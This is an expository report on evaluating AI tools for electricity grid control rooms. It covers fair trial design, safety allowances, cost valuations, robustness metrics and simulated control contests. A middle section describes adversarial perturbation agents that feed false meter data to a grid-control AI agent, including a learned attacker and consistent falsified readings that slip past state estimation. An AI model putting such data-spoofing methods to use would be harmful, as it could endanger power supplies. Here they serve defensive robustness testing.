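A better score is evidence of an improvement only if four things are true. The metrics must cover what matters. The AI-supported operation and the existing one must have had the same conditions, information and authority. The gain must not have come from reducing safety margins, and it must last after people and markets adapt.

A score can leave out something important, such as who pays. Many electricity markets pay every generator the price of the most expensive one running, so a plan could reduce the total cost of generation and still raise bills. Nazemi and Giacomoni used Perfect Dispatch to value a scheme that pays consumers to use less power. They counted the payments as a cost and also examined prices and generators' revenue. The AI4REALNET project goes much further, with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, including workload, trust and long-term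 effects on people, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. A longer list leaves fewer gaps but makes it easier for a developer to pick out favourable results. A trial can deal with both problems by naming a few deciding measures in advance and publishing the results for all the others.

A trial can easily put the tool and the engineer under unequal conditions by accident. A database of last winter's measurements may contain corrections that arrived hours later, while the engineer had only the raw readings. The record may also show her running an expensive plant while a cheaper one stood idle, but omit the telephone call that told her the cheaper one was under repair. A trial should use the data as they stood at each decision and give both sides the same list of permitted actions. Operators should also examine the tool's biggest wins, because those are the cases where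 the record is most likely to be missing a fact.

A tool can also save money by running closer to the limits. In another invented case, the old procedure costs 100 units and keeps flows at least 10% below the lines' limits after any single fault. Each percentage point of this headroom costs 1 unit. A tool that costs 94 units but leaves only 6% headroom saves 6 units, of which 4 come from the thinner margin and 2 are a real gain, because the old procedure would have cost 96 with the same headroom. The trial should hold both methods to the same headroom, or run each at several levels and compare the costs at every level.

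*Practices on real-time market operation evaluation* (Chen and Bresler, 2010), by PJM engineers, describes an evaluation that weighs operating risk against economic efficiency. PJM's public announcement gives only the savings. The turbines it mentions are often on standby in case the grid needs them, so the dollar figures don't show whether scheduling became more accurate or the reserve became smaller.

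A tool that forecasts demand more accurately can keep the grid equally safe with less reserve. If forecasts are typically wrong by 500 MW, a reserve of 1,000 MW covers a shortfall on about 98% of evenings. Reducing the typical error to 400 MW allows the same cover with 800 MW, which is a legitimate saving. ESO (2022), the British system operator before it became NESO, expected a similar benefit from better monitoring, which would let it use power links to other countries with "smaller risk margins". A fair comparison therefore keeps the risk equal. But a smaller reserve gives less protection against surprises, so the trial should also test both methods against the same unexpected faults.

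A real gain may shrink as people adapt to the tool. Suppose the tool replaces a gas plant that charges £130 per megawatt-hour with one that charges £100. At last winter's prices, it saves £30 per megawatt-hour. In a live market, the second plant's owner may notice that the control room now calls on the plant whenever it is the cheaper of the two, and raise its price to £128. Society still benefits if the second plant burns less fuel, but consumers save only £2. A replay of past data can't show this because recorded prices don't respond to the tool. Operators also adapt, for example by checking the tool's advice less. The trial therefore needs a live stage long enough for both changes to happen, and another measurement about a year later.

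### Three possible tests

If all four premises hold, the team still needs a rule for cases where some measures improve and others get worse. The strictest rule requires the tool to be better on every measure. This prevents anyone from trading safety for money, but even a better tool is very unlikely to pass when the list of measures is long. If a tool is better on all 62 of AI4REALNET's indicators, and a trial has an independent 95% chance of confirming each improvement, the trial has only a 4% chance of confirming them all. ARIA's aim is a more practical version of this rule, with only two requirements, better performance and better robustness.

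A more lenient rule requires a lower cost and allows safety to be worse by no more than a fixed amount. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test. They use it when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take and only has to be about as effective as the old one. They call the fixed amount the non-inferiority margin, but "allowance" is less easy to confuse with the safety margin on a power line. If M is the allowance, the trial has to show with a chosen level of confidence that:

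new breach rate − old breach rate < M

For example, suppose the allowance is 2 breaches per 1,000 hours, and that in 10,000 hours each, the old method breaches the N-1 rule 200 times and the tool 195 times. Their rates are 20 and 19.5 per 1,000 hours. The standard error of the difference is √(200 + 195)/10, or about 2. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or −0.5 + 3.3 = 2.8. The tool fails, although it had fewer breaches, because the data don't rule out that it is worse by more than 2. With the same rates over 40,000 hours for each method, the limit falls to 1.1 and the tool passes.

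This test puts the burden of proof on the new tool. A weaker trial might show only that there was no significant difference in safety, a result that a one-evening trial would almost always produce.

A weighted sum combines all the measures into one score, usually in money. If a tool saves £3 million a year but causes ten more breaches a year, it is an improvement only if each breach is valued at less than £300,000. This makes the trade-off explicit, but a large enough saving could justify any number of breaches, and whoever chooses the weights may decide the result.

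It would be sensible to apply a non-inferiority test for safety, then compare a weighted sum of costs, delays and emissions. A tool could pass both and still fall short of ARIA's aim, because it might be no more robust than today's control room. The operator could then spend part of the saving on robustness. For example, if the tool saves 6 points at equal risk, the operator could spend 2 on extra reserve, and the service would still be 4 points cheaper and better protected.

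### Setting the allowance

The allowance should depend on how much harm it permits. Two more breaches per 1,000 hours is about 18 more a year. If one breach in 10,000 leads to a blackout that costs £1 billion, each breach has an expected cost of £100,000, and the allowance permits about £1.8 million a year in extra risk. That is too much if the tool saves £1 million, but may be acceptable if it saves £60 million. The one-in-10,000 figure is the hardest to establish because large blackouts are rare.

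Drug researchers often measure the existing treatment's benefit over a placebo and allow a new treatment to lose only a small part of it. On a grid, the equivalent of a placebo can be doing nothing. If an unattended grid would breach the rule 220 times per 1,000 hours and engineers reduce this to 20, they prevent 200 breaches. Allowing 2 more breaches under the AI system than under the engineers would give up 1% of that protection.

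The team has to set the allowance before the trial and compare later versions of the tool with the original baseline. If each version were allowed a breach rate 10% higher than the previous version's, five successive versions could raise the rate by 61% even though each had passed its test.

The developer should not set the allowance alone, because a larger one makes the tool easier to sell. European air traffic control has a legal process for similar decisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) has separate articles on assessing the safety of a change and on safety criteria. STAC (2021), the technical service of French civil aviation, says the article on criteria introduces the concept of "as safe as before". The air traffic service provider determines the criteria for its own change, and EASA has proposed guidance on how to do this. In France, the national authority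 also publishes its interpretation of what providers must show.

Taken literally, "as safe as before" allows no reduction in safety. A tool exactly as safe as the old method would then fail a statistical test 95% of the time, because it could pass only by appearing clearly safer. Someone therefore has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The old method's safety may also be uncertain, because many air traffic systems predate formal safety assessment and the main evidence for them is years of service.

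Passengers and electricity customers bear much of the risk but have little say in such a process. ARIA's plan for affected people to deliberate over acceptable risks would give them more say. In the revised thesis, Ammann looks for bargaining methods that could turn their different preferences into numbers. An allowance is a good subject for deliberation because a panel could understand a choice such as 18 more breaches a year in return for £60 million.

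### How yearly savings become billions

ESO's 2022 case for new control-centre systems is an example of a valuation on the scale ARIA wanted. ESO compared the new systems with keeping its existing tools, and estimated benefits of £422 million over the five years to March 2026 and costs of £247 million.

| Benefit | Five-year value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lower carbon emissions | £226m | ESO's instructions influence 5% of the power sector's emissions |
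| Lower congestion costs | £108m | New tools reduce these costs by 5% |
| Use of flexible technology | £80m | ESO unlocks 3% of a possible £1.34bn a year |
| Better use of links to other countries | £6m | ESO unlocks 2% of their value |
| Fewer failures of the balancing system | £2m | Unplanned downtime falls from 2.4 hours a year to 1 |

The congestion figure has the most direct evidence. An earlier innovation project found that new tools could cut congestion costs by 3% to 12%, and ESO assumed 5%. ESO forecast congestion costs of £1,457 million for 2025/26, so the estimated benefit that year is £73 million. The estimates for earlier years are smaller because the systems would be only partly in place.

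More than half of the total comes from carbon. ESO compared a scenario in which Britain decarbonises slowly with one in which it does so quickly. In the final year, their emissions differ by almost 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which ESO valued at £264 a tonne. It then claimed 5% of that value, or £130 million. This claim depends on a judgement that the emissions under ESO's influence would follow the slow path with the old tools and the fast path with the new ones.

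The carbon values ESO used were about 15 times higher than in its previous plan, because government guidance had changed. At the old values, the carbon benefit would be about £15 million and the total £211 million, which is less than the planned spending. The valuation is a weighted sum, so changing one weight doubled the total without any change to the control room. Reducing failures of the balancing system accounts for less than 0.5% of the benefits, although ESO says it left out benefits that were hard to quantify. A demonstration that made the grid much more robust could therefore appear to have almost no value in a calculation of this kind.

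ESO put the five-year net present value at £270 million, with a range of £46 million to £570 million. The central figure is higher than benefits minus costs because ESO spreads capital spending over seven years, so some of it falls outside the five-year period. ESO calculated the ten-year value of £1,031 million by repeating the forecast for the final year, in which benefits exceed costs by about £200 million, five more times. After discounting, the repeated years add roughly £760 million, nearly three-quarters of the ten-year value.

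The next table extends the same £200 million a year to twenty years and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value over 20 years |
|---|---|
| £200m every year, discounted at 3.5% | £2.8bn |
| Discount rate of 7% | £2.1bn |
| No benefit for the first five years | £1.9bn |
| Benefits end after ten years | £1.7bn |
| Carbon at the earlier values | £1.1bn |
| Only one-sixth of the gain needs AI | £0.5bn |

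The share of the gain that needs AI matters most here, followed by the value of carbon. Doubling the discount rate makes less difference than either. The one-sixth share comes from the invented example, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

Some published totals also combine actual savings with hoped-for savings. National Grid DSO (2025), which operates regional electricity networks, reports a benefit of £2.46 billion, before costs, from one activity over two years. That figure adds together benefits that the company classes as "realised", "unlocked" and "ambition". The billions of pounds in Dalrymple's thesis are a forecast that assumes full deployment.

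A later AI tool also can't claim savings that ESO's new systems have already made by the time it arrives.

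## What robustness means and how it is scored

ESO's valuation gave robustness almost no weight, but a tool has to improve robustness to meet ARIA's aim. The team running a demonstration would therefore need a way to measure the robustness of both the tool and the control room it is meant to outperform.

### One failed meter and five properties

Robustness is easy to confuse with reliability, resilience, resistance to attack and the ability to handle new conditions. A single fault in a hypothetical substation can show the differences. One line brings in 500 MW, and two others carry away 300 MW and 200 MW. A dispatch tool reads a meter on each line. The meter on the 300 MW line freezes and keeps sending an old reading of 220 MW.

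Reliability is how consistently a system works over time in the conditions its designers planned for. A tool can be reliable without being robust to a frozen meter. If the meter freezes for one hour a year and the tool works the rest of the year, the tool is available 99.99% of the time, but during that hour it may treat the 220 MW reading as correct and recommend sending more power down a line that is already full.

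A more robust tool would use the fact that the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it. It would subtract 200 from 500 to get the right figure of 300 MW, and perform almost as well as before.

Resilience is how well a tool recovers after its performance drops. A tool that stops giving advice when a meter freezes is not robust to that fault, because the engineers lose its help completely. It is still resilient if it starts again within a minute of the repair. The tool that subtracts could be robust but not resilient, if it kept using its estimate after the repair until someone restarted it by hand the next morning.

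Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than accidental faults. An intruder who controls all three meters can report 400 MW coming in and 200 MW going out on each of the other lines. The tool accepts these readings because the power in equals the power out, and the line actually carrying 300 MW appears to have plenty of spare capacity. An accidental fault would rarely produce wrong readings that are this consistent.

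The tool could also fail because the grid has changed. Suppose it handles a frozen meter correctly, and then a company connects a battery to the substation. A month after the first fault, the meter freezes again while the battery is charging at 50 MW. Subtraction still gives 300 MW, but only 250 MW is flowing down the line.

Testers can therefore check a claim of robustness only if it specifies the disturbance, as in "robust to the loss of any one meter, provided the equipment list is correct".

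The score a tool needs also depends on who acts on its output. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that moderate reliability may be enough when people review an AI system's work, but that a fully automated system that fails unpredictably 10% of the time is unacceptable. An engineer who knew about the battery could correct the estimate, but only if she was still checking the tool's figures.

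### Scoring a grid agent that receives false data

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but gives no detailed method for assessing their robustness. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, by Timothy Tjhay, Ricardo Bessa and José Paulos, proposes one for AI agents that manage grid congestion. The agents work in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, and earn a reward at each step for running the simulated grid well.

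Tjhay and colleagues add a second program, called a perturbation agent, which changes the data before they reach the AI agent but leaves the grid itself unchanged. For example, the AI agent may receive a reading of 80 MW for a line that is carrying 95 MW. The researchers can run the same period with true and false data, so any difference in the result comes from how the AI agent reacted. The method tests how the agent performs with bad information. Testing how it performs with a broken line would require changing the grid.

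They measure robustness by the stability of the agent's actions and by the effect on its reward. In its simplest form, the reward measure is a ratio:

robustness = reward with the disturbance / reward without it

An agent that normally earns 50 points and earns 37 with false data scores 74%. Stability needs a separate measure because an agent might switch back and forth between two equally good plans without losing any reward, and an engineer would still struggle to use a tool whose recommendation changed every five minutes. An agent might also change only one action in a whole evening and lose a power line because of it.

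Resilience, in this method, is recovery from a drop in performance. One simple way to calculate it is to count the steps until the reward returns to normal and add up what the agent lost in the meantime:

total loss = sum over all steps of (normal reward − disturbed reward)

The ratio alone does not show whether an agent has recovered. In an invented example, two agents normally earn 10 points a step. After a disturbance, the first earns 10, 6, 4, 7 and 10 points over five steps, while the second earns 10 and then 6.75 at every later step. Each has a total of 37, so their robustness scores are the same, although only the first has recovered. If the test continued for another five steps, the first agent's score would rise to 87% and the second's would fall to about 71%, so the result depends on the length of the test.

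The researchers used three kinds of perturbation agent. A random agent alters readings much as noise or faulty equipment would. A gradient-based agent uses the AI agent's neural network to calculate which small changes would affect its output most. Suppose a network acts when 0.8 times one reading plus 0.1 times another exceeds 5. If the readings are 6 and 3, the total is 5.1 and the network acts. Lowering the first reading by 0.15 would stop it, while the second would have to fall by 1, so the gradient-based agent would change the first.

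The last kind learns by trial and error how to do the most damage. It can train over whole runs, so it may learn that hiding a slowly growing overload does more harm than causing one bad decision.

Tjhay and colleagues tested one AI agent on a simulated grid with 14 buses. The agent mostly kept more than 90% of its normal score under the random and gradient-based disturbances, but less than 30% under the learned attacker. It would have looked robust if they had run only the first two tests, even though the gradient method is designed to find weaknesses.

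The experiment is good evidence that the choice of disturbance matters, but weaker evidence about real control rooms. Its grid was far smaller than the 793-bus grid on which Giraud and colleagues verified their network. The attacker could practise repeatedly against the agent, which a real intruder could do only with a copy of the agent or a close imitation. Grid operators run state estimation software, which compares overlapping measurements and rejects many bad ones before anyone acts on them. An agent given the filtered measurements might do much better, although an attacker can sometimes get false readings through the filter if they are consistent with each other, as in the substation with three meters.

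The researchers also didn't compare the agent with human operators or a conventional controller, and they left setting a pass mark to future work. The result of under 30% shows that the agent has a serious weakness, but not whether an engineer looking at the same false readings would have done better.

Regulators have begun to offer more practical guidance. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, includes a self-assessment questionnaire and an annex of metrics and test methods. Such guidance is general, so each industry still has to decide which disturbances its systems must withstand.

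### The AI4REALNET evaluation scheme

AI4REALNET is trying to settle what robustness means and how to score it for grids, railways and air traffic together. The project began with its *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures*, which specified tasks based on real operations and the indicators for judging performance on them. It plans to validate its methods on six such tasks, according to its GitHub page, where it shares its software.

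The full scheme's 62 indicators and 12 scenarios cover three subjects: technical performance, including how well a method copes with larger networks; robustness and safety; and the balance between AI and people. The tests run in Grid2Op, the Flatland railway simulator and the BlueSky air traffic simulator. Each domain has its own perturbation agents to imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's website for research results.

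The indicators separate robustness from resilience, as the grid experiment does. Robustness indicators measure how much a disturbance affects the AI, and resilience indicators measure how it recovers. Workload, trust and usability are tested separately, with people using the project's shared interface. This separation is sensible because a good usability score shouldn't offset a poor response to a cyberattack.

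Twelve scenarios is still a small number, an average of four per domain, while a national grid has thousands of components that could fail. Developers can vary the weather, traffic and timing within a scenario, so coverage may be much wider, depending on how they choose those variations.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns that are meant to produce all the results. In May 2026 CORDIS listed the protocol and 20 publications from the project, including the experiment with false data and TenneT's usability study, but no results from either campaign. CORDIS also reports that an agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed other learned agents. This comparison, again between AI systems, measured performance, not robustness.

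The project is also working on software that predicts when an AI agent is about to fail. Bessa lists this software as part of the project's open-source grid assistant. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design with the same purpose, in which the agent alerts the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its actions. Such an alarm could make the whole operation more robust without improving the agent.

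Suppose an agent scores 30 during a disturbance and an engineer working alone would score 85. If an alarm gave her enough time to take over in 80% of cases, the average would be 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30, or 74. But an attacker who falsified the agent's data might also make the alarm fail, if both used the same readings. The trial should therefore test the agent and the alarm together.

### How the weights decide the ranking

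Once a trial has scores for ordinary and disturbed conditions, someone has to decide how much each should count. In an invented example, tool A scores 95 in normal conditions and 60 under the worst disturbance on the list, while tool B scores 90 and 80. Tool A is better most of the time, but it loses 35 points in the disturbance and B loses only 10.

If the disturbance occurs on a fraction p of evenings, the average scores are:

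A: 95 − 35p

B: 90 − 10p

They are equal when 25p = 5, so the ranking flips when p is 1 in 5.

| Evenings with the disturbance | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| 10% | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 81.0 | 86.0 |

A modern grid is very unlikely to have a severe disturbance on one evening in five, so a simple average would nearly always favour tool A. But a simple average gives a point lost in a crisis the same weight as a point lost on a quiet evening. If a point lost on a quiet evening means slightly more fuel used and a point lost in a crisis means homes without power, the crisis points should count for more.

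If each crisis point counts k times as much as an ordinary one, the ranking reverses at p = 1/(1 + 4k). With k at 10, tool B is better if the disturbance occurs on more than about nine evenings a year. With k at 100, the threshold is a little less than one evening a year. Two people could agree on every test result and still choose different tools because they disagree about k.

Comparing tools only by the share of their normal score that they keep in the disturbance would avoid choosing k, but it can rank a bad tool first. Tool A keeps 63% and B keeps 89%. A third tool that scored 50 in all conditions would keep 100%, although it scores lower than both A and B even in the disturbance.

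ARIA's double requirement is a better way to avoid the choice. Suppose existing operations score 88 in normal conditions and 75 in the disturbance. Tool B improves on both figures, while tool A fails on robustness however rare the disturbance is. But if existing operations score 85 in the disturbance, neither tool passes. The verdict on tool B thus depends on how today's control room performs under the same disturbance, which trials seldom measure.

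### Who chooses the disturbances

Tool A scored 60 because of one disturbance on the list. If its score under the next-worst disturbance is 85, removing that one item would make tool A look robust. A developer free to choose the list could do this without falsifying anything. Similarly, the agent tested by Tjhay and colleagues would have seemed safe if it had been tested without the learned attacker.

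An independent team should therefore write the list. It could publish the types of disturbance, so that developers know what to prepare for, and keep the exact cases secret, so that they can't train the tool on them. It could also use a learned attacker to search for damaging cases, but should limit what the attacker can do. An attacker that can falsify every reading at once will defeat any controller, so the results wouldn't help buyers choose a tool. The limit might be up to three meters, each wrong by up to 20%, and a proved bound could then cover every case within it.

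The number of possible failure combinations quickly becomes too large to list them all. A network of 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three. Simultaneous failures can also be common. If each component is out of service 1% of the time and outages are independent, at least two will be out together about a quarter of the time.

Past records can help choose the combinations, but they leave out anything that hasn't happened yet. Research on traffic lights has the same problem. Very few cities use learned controllers, and *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) notes that most studies of them rely on simulations or historical data, which miss the uncertainties of live traffic.

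### Putting people through the same test

A computer can run an AI tool through 50 disturbances in a morning. Testing eight crews of operators on the same 50, at half an hour each, would take 200 hours in a training simulator and keep the crews from their normal shifts. This helps explain why researchers often test the tool without comparing it with the existing operation.

The omission can make a tool look worse than it is. Tool A is an improvement if it scores 60 under a disturbance in which the existing control room would score 40, even though it has lost more than a third of its normal performance. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that grid operators have little automated help in choosing remedies and rely on experience and manual simulation. These methods may be too slow in a complicated fault.

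The omission can also make a tool look better compared with people, because people have ways of coping that the simulator doesn't include. An operator who distrusts a reading can telephone the substation. An air traffic controller who can't reach an aircraft by radio can ask another pilot to pass on a message. A fair test would give operators the same false readings as the tool and let them telephone someone to check.

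People sometimes go much further than this. On 11 September 2001, authorities ordered every civilian aircraft in US airspace to land. The 9/11 Commission called the order unprecedented and found that controllers handled it with great skill, with about 4,500 aircraft landing without incident. A list of disturbances written that summer would probably not have included such an order, and a tool trained to keep traffic flowing might have had no suitable action to recommend.

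Improvisation can also make a crisis worse, and people tend to remember the times it worked. A trial could look for both outcomes by including a few events that neither the operators nor the tool's developers know about in advance. The referees would allow any action that the real control room could take, even if the simulator did not support it. The scores would depend partly on the referees' judgement, so they would be harder to reproduce than a ratio of rewards. They would still be better evidence about unexpected events than scores from a test with more of the expected ones.

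Decision support has an advantage over autonomous control here because a human operator is still present and might improvise. The trial should check whether operators can still improvise after a year of using the tool.

### One model in many control rooms

A tool can perform well in every control room that tests it and still create a new risk when they all use it. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AI4REALNET's assistant is now available to users worldwide. The project's partners include TenneT and its French counterpart, RTE. Sharing the software lets more people inspect it and saves each operator from building its own, but it also exposes every operator that uses it to the same faults.

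Suppose ten control rooms each use a tool with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If every failure comes from a fault in a shared model that affects all ten at once, the chance is 1%, or about once a century. Reliability engineers often assume something in between. If a tenth of each tool's failures come from a shared cause, all ten fail together about once in a thousand years.

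All three cases average one failure per decade across the ten rooms. But failures that occur together do more harm, because a grid short of power normally gets help from its neighbours. A heatwave over half a continent could expose every copy of a model to the same unfamiliar conditions on the same afternoon. An attacker who had practised on one copy could use the same false readings against the others.

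Operators who share a model could run into problems even when no copy is faulty. Three operators might each see the same 500 MW of spare power in a neighbouring country, and their tools might each recommend importing 400 MW. Each recommendation is reasonable on its own, but together they add up to 1,200 MW. A trial in one control room wouldn't reveal this, so the robustness test should include a scenario in which several copies of the tool run on connected grids.

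Defenders of shared AI tools can fairly reply that conventional software already carries this risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. Backups can have the same weakness. In 2023, one flight plan stopped both the main British flight-planning system and its identical backup. Replacing a widely shared program with a shared AI tool might add little to the risk.

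The reply starts the comparison in the right place, but it doesn't show that the two risks are equal. Programmers can often trace a conventional fault to a few lines of code and correct them within hours. A fault in a neural network may have no such location, and retraining the network could introduce others. Products from different companies might also be built on the same underlying model, so an operator who bought two tools for safety could get the same mistake from both.

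Using different models in neighbouring control rooms would reduce the risk, though probably by less than it seems. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than chance would explain, partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone. AI models trained on similar data could easily fail on the same cases too.

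Staggering the updates would be cheaper. If ten control rooms install a new version one week apart, a fault that appears within days will affect only the first. This gives no protection against a fault that appears only in a rare heatwave, so each control room would also need a backup that works in a different way, such as a conventional optimiser or engineers who can still plan the evening's operations themselves.

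## Electricity grids: what tests have shown

By the usual measures, a new tool for Britain's grid control room could save a lot of money but could hardly make the supply more reliable, because the existing operation is expensive and already works very well.

### The British record

In the year to March 2025, the transmission grid failed to deliver 422 megawatt-hours (MWh) that customers would have used, according to NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Performance Report*. That is about two parts in a million, equivalent to cutting everyone off for 57 seconds. On 644 occasions, circuits tripped or engineers had to disconnect them urgently, but only 28 of these events interrupted anyone's supply.

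The frequency was very steady in the following year. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) lists no occasion when it stayed more than 0.5 hertz from its target for over a minute, and only one when it was off by 0.3 to 0.5 hertz. Voltage went outside its legal limits twice. The control room worked through five planned shutdowns of its balancing-market computer system, totalling almost 14 hours. None of the frequency or voltage problems fell in the months with shutdowns, which suggests the staff have a good fallback for at least a planned loss of software.

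The amount of lost supply varies too much from year to year to judge a new tool by. It fell from 955 MWh in 2021–22 to 44 MWh the year after without the help of any AI tool. It also depends on events that no dispatcher controls. National Grid, which owns the lines in England and Wales, says its reliability fell in 2024–25 partly because of the fire at the North Hyde substation, which closed Heathrow airport.

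Balancing cost £3.093 billion in 2025–26, compared with the £2.7 billion that pv magazine reported for the year before. Most of this goes on congestion, which accounted for £288 million of the £373 million bill in March 2026. Weather can change the cost tenfold within a week. Balancing cost £24.8 million on Thursday 12 March, when it was windy and several Scottish lines were out of service, and £2.5 million the following Thursday, when it was calm.

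To allow for such differences, NESO calculates what each month should have cost from the wholesale price of electricity and the amount of wind power. With the price in pounds per MWh and wind output in terawatt-hours (millions of MWh), the formula is:

benchmark in £ million = 28.76 + 0.87 × price + 23.51 × wind

For March 2026, with a price of £98.28 and 7.1 terawatt-hours of wind power, the formula gives £281 million, which is £92 million below the actual bill. The formula counts all wind power equally, but an unusually large share of that month's wind power came from Scotland, behind the most congested lines.

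The gap between the benchmark and the actual bill typically varied by about £58 million from month to month. An AI tool that cut the bill by 3% would save about £8 million a month. A team would need about 500 months of data, or more than 40 years, to measure that saving with a standard error no larger than a third of it. Comparing monthly bills before and after the tool's introduction is therefore an impractical way to detect a gain of this size. A lower bill also isn't always a saving for consumers. NESO's *Balancing costs* explains that cutting these costs may require more investment elsewhere in the electricity system.

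### What software already decides

Software's share of the work varies a lot between tasks. Since December 2023, NESO's Open Balancing Platform has let engineers dispatch many small units in bulk, and battery dispatch volume is now more than fifteen times its April 2023 level. Switching in substations is still mostly manual. Engineers find suitable switches using experience and various separate calculation tools, according to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*.

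NESO measures the quality of its dispatch with a skip rate. A skip occurs when the control room accepts an offer while a cheaper one is available, for example when it calls a gas engine at £95 per MWh and leaves a battery at £80 unused. Some skips are unavoidable because the battery is almost empty or behind a congested line, and others save money over the whole day.

The size of the improvement in the skip rate depends on the months compared. The rate averaged 30% in the first three months of 2026, down from 40% a year earlier. But in July 2026 NESO reported 39%, only slightly below the 42% of July 2025.

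Skipped offers added up to about 2.6 million MWh in 2025–26. If each skipped MWh raised costs by £10, eliminating every skip would save £26 million, less than 1% of the balancing bill. The skipped volume excludes actions to relieve congestion, which account for most of the spending. NESO did not publish a method for counting skips in those actions until March 2026.

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), written after that year's Iberian blackout, Dalrymple gives a different explanation for the waste. He argues that operators can't tell in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready and waste renewable energy. This explains part of the cost, but most of the British bill comes from the limits of the lines. Better information could let engineers run those lines closer to their limits, but it can't substitute for new lines. Most AI research on transmission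 grids therefore tries to get more power through the existing lines.

### Simulated control contests

The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French grid operator RTE started. Programs control a grid in the Grid2Op simulator and can act every five minutes. They can change the output of power stations (redispatch), use storage, or switch connections in substations. Switching is almost free, unlike redispatch.

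If a line stays overloaded, the simulator disconnects it and its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends when the grid collapses. Contest scores combine operating costs with a heavy charge for the energy that a collapsed grid fails to deliver, so a program can't win by saving money if it then causes a blackout.

The 2022 contest used a grid with 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. England and Wales have more than 300 transmission substations, so this was a much more realistic size than the 14-bus grid in the false-data experiment. The Viennese company enliteAI built the winning program, which its researchers describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023).

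The program combines a conventional optimiser for redispatch with a neural network that proposes switching actions. The network learned by trial and error with a modified version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. When a line is about to overload, the program simulates redispatch and switching separately and uses the one that lowers the highest line load more. If neither is enough, it tries them together. Simple rules govern its other decisions, such as leaving a safe grid alone and returning switches to their normal positions afterwards.

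With both remedies, the program had a survival rate of 82% on the contest grid, compared with 75% for the redispatch optimiser alone, and its redispatch costs were 60% lower. The developers measured these results themselves, although the program also won the contest. An 82% survival rate would be disastrous on a real grid, but the scenarios were deliberately hard and represented the year 2050.

Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested the program as a day-ahead planner on about 245 simulated days with congestion. A setting between 0 and 1 determined how strongly the program favored switching over redispatch.

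| Preference for switching | Congestion left, compared with doing nothing | Redispatch, compared with redispatch only | Switching, compared with switching only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 96% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 20% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 3% | 85% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 0% | 100% |

At the middle setting, the program avoided four-fifths of the redispatch and left less congestion. Switching alone left almost eight times as much congestion as redispatch alone, so the learned part would have been a poor replacement for the optimiser.

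These results don't show how much of the gain came from learning. The redispatch optimiser was at a disadvantage because it couldn't use switches. Any reasonable method of choosing switches might have produced much of the gain. A fairer baseline would be a conventional search over the same switching actions, such as the one in TenneT's GridOptions.

The robustness test gave mixed results. The researchers fixed the switching plans, then changed the wind output from what the plans had assumed. In two cases, all wind output rose or fell by 10%. In the other two, it rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with potentially disastrous overloads. The plans used switching alone, and redispatch might have repaired some of them. The test didn't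 show whether a redispatch plan would have coped better with the same changes.

Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on real grids, partly because operators would skip switching actions that achieve little. They also cite earlier research in which machine-learning agents outperformed humans at choosing switching actions. That is a much narrower task than running a control room, where engineers also deal with repairs, telephone calls and faulty data.

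In *RL2Grid* (2025), Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues tried to make such comparisons more consistent by building a common set of tasks on RTE's simulator with the help of grid operators. They added simple operating rules based on human expertise and tested standard learning methods on the tasks. Based on the results, they called for new methods that could handle real grids.

### Language-model agents

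Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can make mistakes in long calculations, so grid researchers usually have them choose which engineering program to run and explain its results. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) had language models run conventional programs for optimal power flow and N-1 checks. They reported correct solutions on standard test grids with every model they tried, including small ones.

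The conventional programs did the calculations, so this test mainly showed that a language model could send them the right request. That could save an engineer time, but it wouldn't give her a better plan than those programs could already produce. A useful baseline would be an ordinary menu that starts the programs with a few clicks.

*Grid-Agent* (2025), by Zhang, Saber and colleagues, gives the language model a larger role. The model proposes switching, battery and load-cutting actions to bring a grid back within its limits. Another part of the system tests the plan in a power-flow simulation and reverses it if it doesn't work. This check is similar to ARIA's gatekeeper but covers only the simulated conditions.

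Both studies used small test grids and language models from 2025, so their success rates are probably already out of date. Both also used a separate checker, which is likely to remain useful with better models. If the checker is conventional software with correct data, it can catch many of the language model's mistakes before they affect the grid.

### SAGEflex and small devices

SAGEflex, the Oxford project on coordinating household devices, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* forecasts that the British system will take on millions of these devices over the next decade, which together would provide as much flexibility as several large power plants.

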